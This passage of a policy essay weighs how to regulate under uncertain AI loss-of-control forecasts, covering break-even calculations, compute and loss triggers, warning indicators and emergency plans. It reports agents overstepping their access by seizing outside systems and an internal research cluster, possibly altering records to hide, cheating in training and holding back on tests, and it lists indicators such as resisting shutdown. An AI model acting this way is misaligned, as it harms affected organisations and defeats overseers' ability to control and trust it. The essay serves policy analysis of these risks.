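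The ratio cannot explain every disagreement, though. Someone who started at 2% would need evidence more than five times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one to reach Hubinger's 10%. Amodei gave the 25% figure in September 2025, before the July events, so they could not have influenced it.

Multiplying the odds again for each new incident would also be a mistake. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over a German wiki and OpenAI's own research cluster. If the same training habits led to all three incidents, the second and third add much less evidence than the first.

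### How to score Cotra's forecast in February 2027

The deadline for Cotra's forecast is around 28 February. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do unless security improves dramatically, so it could be correct even if no agent ever tries to do it.

The clearest confirmation of Cotra's forecast would be a finding that agents had run a hidden deployment for weeks at a leading company, despite a competent effort to find and remove them. A repeat of the 19 July incident would not be enough, because OpenAI started removing those agents within about a day. A program that kept running unnoticed because someone forgot to switch it off would not be enough either.

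Without a real case, the best evidence would come from an exercise in which a company builds a realistic copy of its internal systems and tells its most capable agents to set up a hidden deployment there. Its usual security staff would run the copy as they run the original. The forecast would gain support if the agents often kept a deployment going for weeks, and lose much of it if they kept failing even with generous computing budgets and help from experts at getting the most out of models. METR's planned repeat of its spring risk assessment could supply some of this evidence, but someone outside METR should help judge the result, since Cotra works there.

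Such an exercise could underestimate agents' abilities, because they might recognise the test and hold back, and because security staff who know that an exercise is under way will search harder than usual. It could also overestimate their abilities, because the copy might lack some of the real network's alarms.

We would learn much less from a February with no reports of a hidden deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that one existed somewhere, and a 50% chance that companies would have found it if it did. Hearing nothing would lower the chance that one existed only to about 5%. The lack of reports would be even weaker evidence about whether agents could set one up if they tried.

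Any score given in February should also be provisional. Anthropic did not find its agents' January break-in until August, so evidence of a deployment running in February might not appear until autumn, and might never appear if the agents had altered the records.

The word "likely" also makes the forecast harder to score. If Cotra meant 70%, she should expect to be wrong three times in ten, so one wrong forecast would be only modest evidence against her judgement. Before the deadline, she could state a probability, how long a deployment must last, and how much security would have to improve for the forecast no longer to apply. Critics could do the same, and name the exercise result that would change their minds.

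## How an uncertain forecast should shape policy

Legislators have to decide whether to regulate AI agents before they can check every forecast. If Cotra is right, agents will be able to run hidden deployments by the end of February 2027, and rules written after the first one is discovered could come too late. But if she is wrong, strict rules could hold back useful products for nothing. Governments face the same problem with floods and epidemics, but they have long records of those, while estimates for AI vary enormously.

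### Illustration: when a measure pays for itself

One way to start is to compare the cost of a measure with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability that control fails without the measure, r the share of that risk the measure would remove, L the loss if control fails, and C the cost of the measure. On average, the measure pays for itself if

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L). Anyone who accepts the values of C, r and L and thinks failure is more likely than this should favour the measure.

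The costs and risk reductions below are invented. The first loss is $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year, and the second is a hundred times larger.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Break-even if L is $10 trillion | Break-even if L is $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $50 million | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research | $20 billion | 10% | 2% | 0.02% |
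| Long ban on advanced AI | $5 trillion | 80% | 62.5% | 0.625% |

If a $10 trillion loss were certain, reducing it by 1% through the reporting rule would save $100 billion. The rule costs $50 million, or 0.05% of that saving, so it is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.05%.

With the smaller loss, someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% should support the reporting rule and the waiting period but oppose the ban. Even Christiano's estimate of a nearly 50% chance of a takeover within three years would not justify the ban. But a takeover would probably cost far more than $10 trillion, and with the larger loss the ban would be worth its cost even if the chance of failure were well under 1%. Extinction has no agreed price, so anyone who wants a ban, or almost any other policy, can pick a loss big enough to justify it.

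The break-even probability also depends on the other guesses. If the rest of the world kept building and the ban removed only 20% of the risk, the break-even for a $10 trillion loss would be 250%, meaning the ban would cost more than it saved even if the loss were certain without it. The measures also overlap, so a waiting period removes less risk once good evaluators are working inside a company.

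The calculation is most useful for cheap measures, because they remain worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. Reporting would still be worth its cost at any chance of failure above 1%, even if it cost twice as much as in the table and removed a tenth as much risk.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on p, at least when the loss is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Physics helps astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of extinction by AI, and no record of similar cases to count. The forecaster has only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

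Those judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The median was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. At the larger loss in the table, the median expert should support the ban and the median superforecaster should oppose it.

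A good track record cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. This duty is stronger when the limits burden some people much more than others, as a restriction on open models would.

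A reader commenting under the essay asks whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to state that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it. Deciding not to act also implies a judgment about the risk. In the illustration, a legislator who accepts the other figures but rejects incident reporting as too expensive is acting as if the chance of failure were below 0.05%.

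Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a good argument against a ban, but it is much weaker against a reporting rule, which restricts hardly anyone.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended probabilities as useful for policy in her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues, among other things, that they let the public see who has been consistently right about AI progress. This works only for forecasts that can be checked in time to be useful, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason. Cotra's forecast falls in between, since it has a deadline and can be tested but concerns something nobody has seen happen.

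Another comment under the essay identifies a problem with almost every published estimate. To judge a policy, a legislator needs to know the chance of failure without it. For an asteroid, that baseline is clear, because the rock will stay on course unless someone diverts it. AI companies, however, work on making their products controllable even without the policy, and forecasters rarely specify how much of this work they expect when they estimate "the risk from AI". Christiano's three-year figure is better than most in this respect, because it assumes that companies take no proactive steps.

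Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". That is a sensible first test, but legislators should also ask whether the same policies would be enough if the risk were high. Incident reporting, for example, would not be enough on its own.

### How much evidence to wait for

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They noted that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

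The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues think the first aim of regulation should be to make the risks easier to find and study. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to encourage testing, disclosure and independent research. Both positions support a law requiring companies to disclose more.

The events of 2026 strengthen that shared case, because the companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine after the July attack, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Legislators who wait for better evidence may never get it unless they require its disclosure.

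The harder disagreement is about harm that could become irreversible before the evidence is available. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a well-known version of the precautionary principle, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because it is limited to cost-effective measures, this version still requires weighing costs against benefits, much as the break-even calculation does. It is a good argument for acting on July's evidence without waiting for a catastrophe.

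Krueger's call for a global shutdown depends on a stricter kind of precaution, in which developers must stop because nobody can prove their systems safe. But precaution gives little help when nobody can prove a shutdown safe either. A shutdown might fail in one country and leave the most advanced AI to a less careful developer.

### Keeping options open

A government can also spend money now so that it can act later. It can train inspectors, secure the right to see companies' records, write rules it does not yet enforce, and practise for emergencies. Supporters of an ambitious version of this approach call it "radical optionality". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly asked for tools to slow AI, but did not ask anyone to use them yet.

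This approach suits people who expect to know more in a year. The government will have paid some salaries it didn't need to if the risk turns out to be small, but if the risk is large, officials can act in weeks instead of starting from nothing.

Some choices have effects that are hard to reverse, however. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company that delays the release by a month can still go ahead afterwards. That favours checking such models before release. But a ban can also have lasting effects, because repealing it may not restore a lead that the country's companies lost in the meantime. Anyone who argues for keeping options open should therefore specify which options they mean and who would have them.

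The government also can't wait indefinitely, because an option to slow AI research is worth little if agents have already taken over the computers that run the research. It needs some way of knowing when to stop preparing and start acting.

### Illustration: a pause that waits for an alarm

A law can specify in advance an incident or test result that would trigger a stricter rule. This can help people who disagree about a forecast agree on the law, because someone who expects the trigger never to occur gives up little by accepting the rule.

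Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $10 trillion loss, and a pause costing $500 billion would halve that risk. Pausing now would prevent $250 billion in losses on average, half of what it costs.

Now suppose an alarm would go off in 80% of the cases where control is about to fail and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. A government that paused only after an alarm would pause in 13.5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, this policy would cost $67.5 billion and prevent $200 billion in losses, so it would be worth having even though about seven in ten alarms would be false.

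A late alarm would weaken the case for pausing more than false alarms would. If the alarm came so late that a pause removed only 10% of the risk, the average loss prevented would fall to $40 billion, less than the cost of the pauses. To break even, the alarm would have to come early enough for a pause to remove at least 17% of the risk.

### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is useful for this purpose because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

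A rule based only on whether training used 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, which is strong evidence against relying on that threshold alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic trained these models with fewer operations, and he attributed this to rapid improvements in algorithms, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

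Anthropic now recommends a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says a 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

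Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If developers' efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take a tenth as many in a little over three years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they lowered it, the rule would cover more small companies.

Kaplan's figures also matter for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls them bad news for plans that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller unmonitored clusters might be enough to build dangerous models. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's very largest models having used more. Even so, inspectors who monitor only the biggest clusters could miss a good deal.

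Compute may still be useful for checking whether a company has slowed down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and publish the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The published share would measure how much effort a company puts into progress, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous its models are.

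### Pretraining loss and the alternatives

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. He suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

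Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. But loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

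Limits based on loss might lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could create new safety problems. Kaplan (2026), who welcomes Pachocki's openness, lists this among several drawbacks of such limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

Companies could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite measured loss, so it would appear very bad at predicting text. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

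Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. A rival might steal these discoveries in the meantime, and progress could jump if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still favour the limit, because even a temporary delay gives researchers time and companies could improve the rule later. They want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide.

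It is also hard to predict when developers would reach a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers had set a limit 0.078 below their best model's loss, they would have expected to reach it in three and a half years at the old rate, but in six months at the new one. Other measures of capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree on why.

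Kaplan would instead combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives Anthropic's figures on AI's share of its research and on how well it oversees its agents. These measures are much closer to what people fear than a count of operations. For example, a model's ability to escape monitoring bears directly on Cotra's forecast.

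They are also much easier for a company to interpret in its own favour. An outsider needs to know what counts as research done by AI, which records to trust, and whether a model performed below its ability during a test. Kaplan's proposal includes independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes. If those evaluators cannot publish the result that sets off a trigger, legislators will still have to rely on the company's own account.

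### Warning signs in what agents do

The Institute for Security and Technology based its own warning system on behaviour. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February, it adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulating people or working with other AI systems to get around human control
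- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

A scale from 0 to 5 then rates how serious the situation is. At Level 1, researchers see these behaviours only in tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in ordinary use, and Level 3 adds consistent patterns across several of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or three or more indicators in a single case. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures do not work.

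The paper took no position on the level in February, and the summer's incidents show how hard it is to choose one. One official could argue for Level 2, because the worst behaviour came from tests and the failures in ordinary use, such as the PocketOS deletion, looked isolated. Another could argue for Level 4, because the July agents took resources without permission, planned around oversight and made themselves hard to remove from Hugging Face, whose losses were measurable. The scale doesn't clearly cover an attack like this one, which started in a test but hit a live business.

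Such a scale is useful for briefing a minister. Before it could trigger a legal rule, it would need to specify which conditions must all be met, who decides, and what happens next. "An agent gains administrator control of a system outside its assigned task, and the operator takes more than an hour to notice" would be a better trigger than "Level 3", because two investigators with the same logs would probably agree on whether it had happened.

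Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that dangerous systems may already be widely deployed by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it. A government that reserved its strongest measures for Level 4 could therefore act too late. Governments should attach modest duties to the lower levels, such as telling a regulator or pausing the test involved.

### Preparing for an emergency

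A trigger is useful only if people know how to respond when it is met. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found that governments had no common framework for detecting a loss of control and no clear threshold for treating one as an emergency. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate a problem.

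A year later, OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. OpenAI and Hugging Face then spent days investigating before they realised they were looking at the same attack. Somani and colleagues had recommended regularly practised escalation plans, protected channels for employees to report concerns, and better information sharing between companies and governments. An agreed contact point might have connected the two investigations sooner. These preparations cost little and would also help against human hackers.

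Responding to a loss of control can itself do great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against people. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market crashes. For adversarial cases, it recommends escalating in steps, from monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, data centres and even power supplies.

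The July attack has features of both groups. Nobody planned the agents' cooperation, as in an accident, but the agents also looked for ways around obstacles. A circuit-breaker that cut off the shared package store would probably have helped a lot. It might not have removed programs the agents had already installed elsewhere, so people would still have had to search for those before restoring service. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about larger emergencies, where surviving copies could start again when the restrictions end.

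Shutting down a power grid to stop an AI system could kill many people who depend on medical equipment. Backup power and food supplies would reduce the harm and make it more believable that officials would order a shutdown if necessary. The most drastic measures belong in a plan for the worst case, and a government should not be able to order them based on a forecast.

### Which proposals survive a wrong forecast

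The table applies these tests to the main kinds of proposal. The last column shows whether a measure could take effect by the end of February 2027, the end date of Cotra's forecast.

| Measure | If the forecast is wrong | How easily people could undo it | In effect by the end of February? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Still exposes security failures | Easily | Already law in California; a federal rule is unlikely |
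| Evaluators inside companies | Still catch weak security and misuse | Fairly easily | Only where companies volunteer |
| Power to shut down a system | Useful in other emergencies, but open to abuse | An order is easy to lift; the power may be hard to take back | Only if Congress acts at once and the power needs no new rules |
| Approval before release | Delays useful products, but may catch other dangers | Fairly easily, apart from the lost time | Unlikely |
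| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Gives up progress for little benefit | The rule is easy to lift, but a lost lead may be permanent | Only as voluntary restraint |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause | Imposes very large costs for little benefit | Like the growth limits, with more to lose | Only if Congress passed it almost immediately |

Reporting, evaluators and emergency planning are the best options. They are useful even if estimates of the risk are low, they are easy to change, and they produce the evidence that would be needed to justify stricter measures. The growth limits and the ban are justified only if p, r and L are all high, and adopting them by mistake would do serious harm.

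Timing makes the choice harder. Even if Congress passed the SAFE draft in January, most of its measures would start more than 16 months after the February date in Cotra's forecast. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed the same month, its 90-day deadline would not arrive until April. Apart from emergency powers that start almost immediately, the only protection in place by February would come from existing law and the companies themselves.

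A later law would still be useful. If agents can keep a hidden deployment running in February 2027, more capable ones will presumably be able to do so in 2028, and companies will still need inspecting. But the timing is a reason to introduce the law in stages. Reporting and access for evaluators need little preparation and could begin within weeks. Licensing and safety standards need definitions that hold up in court, and hurrying those could produce rules that go out of date as easily as the 10^26 threshold.

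### The costs of false alarms and of government power

Intervention can do harm. The June export controls cut off all of Fable 5's users, and limits on American models made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself in July.

Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to look less carefully when the next one stops a test, and voters to stop believing the warnings. The remedy is to keep the first response small. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing work wastes an afternoon if the alarm is false. A national pause would disrupt far more work, so it needs much better evidence.

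The power to intervene is also a risk, because officials could use it to favour or punish particular companies. A government that allows only a few approved developers will find it easier to control what their AI does. Legislators should count the risk of such abuse as part of a measure's cost. In the first illustration, a 1% chance of an abuse costing $2 trillion would add $20 billion to the cost of the waiting period and raise its break-even probability from 2% to 4%.

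The court test in Anthropic's leaked bill would guard against abuse, but it could take too long in a fast-moving emergency. A better arrangement would let officials issue an order immediately, on published grounds, and have a court review it within days. The order would expire after a few weeks unless the court renewed it on new evidence, so an uncertain forecast alone could justify only a short restriction.
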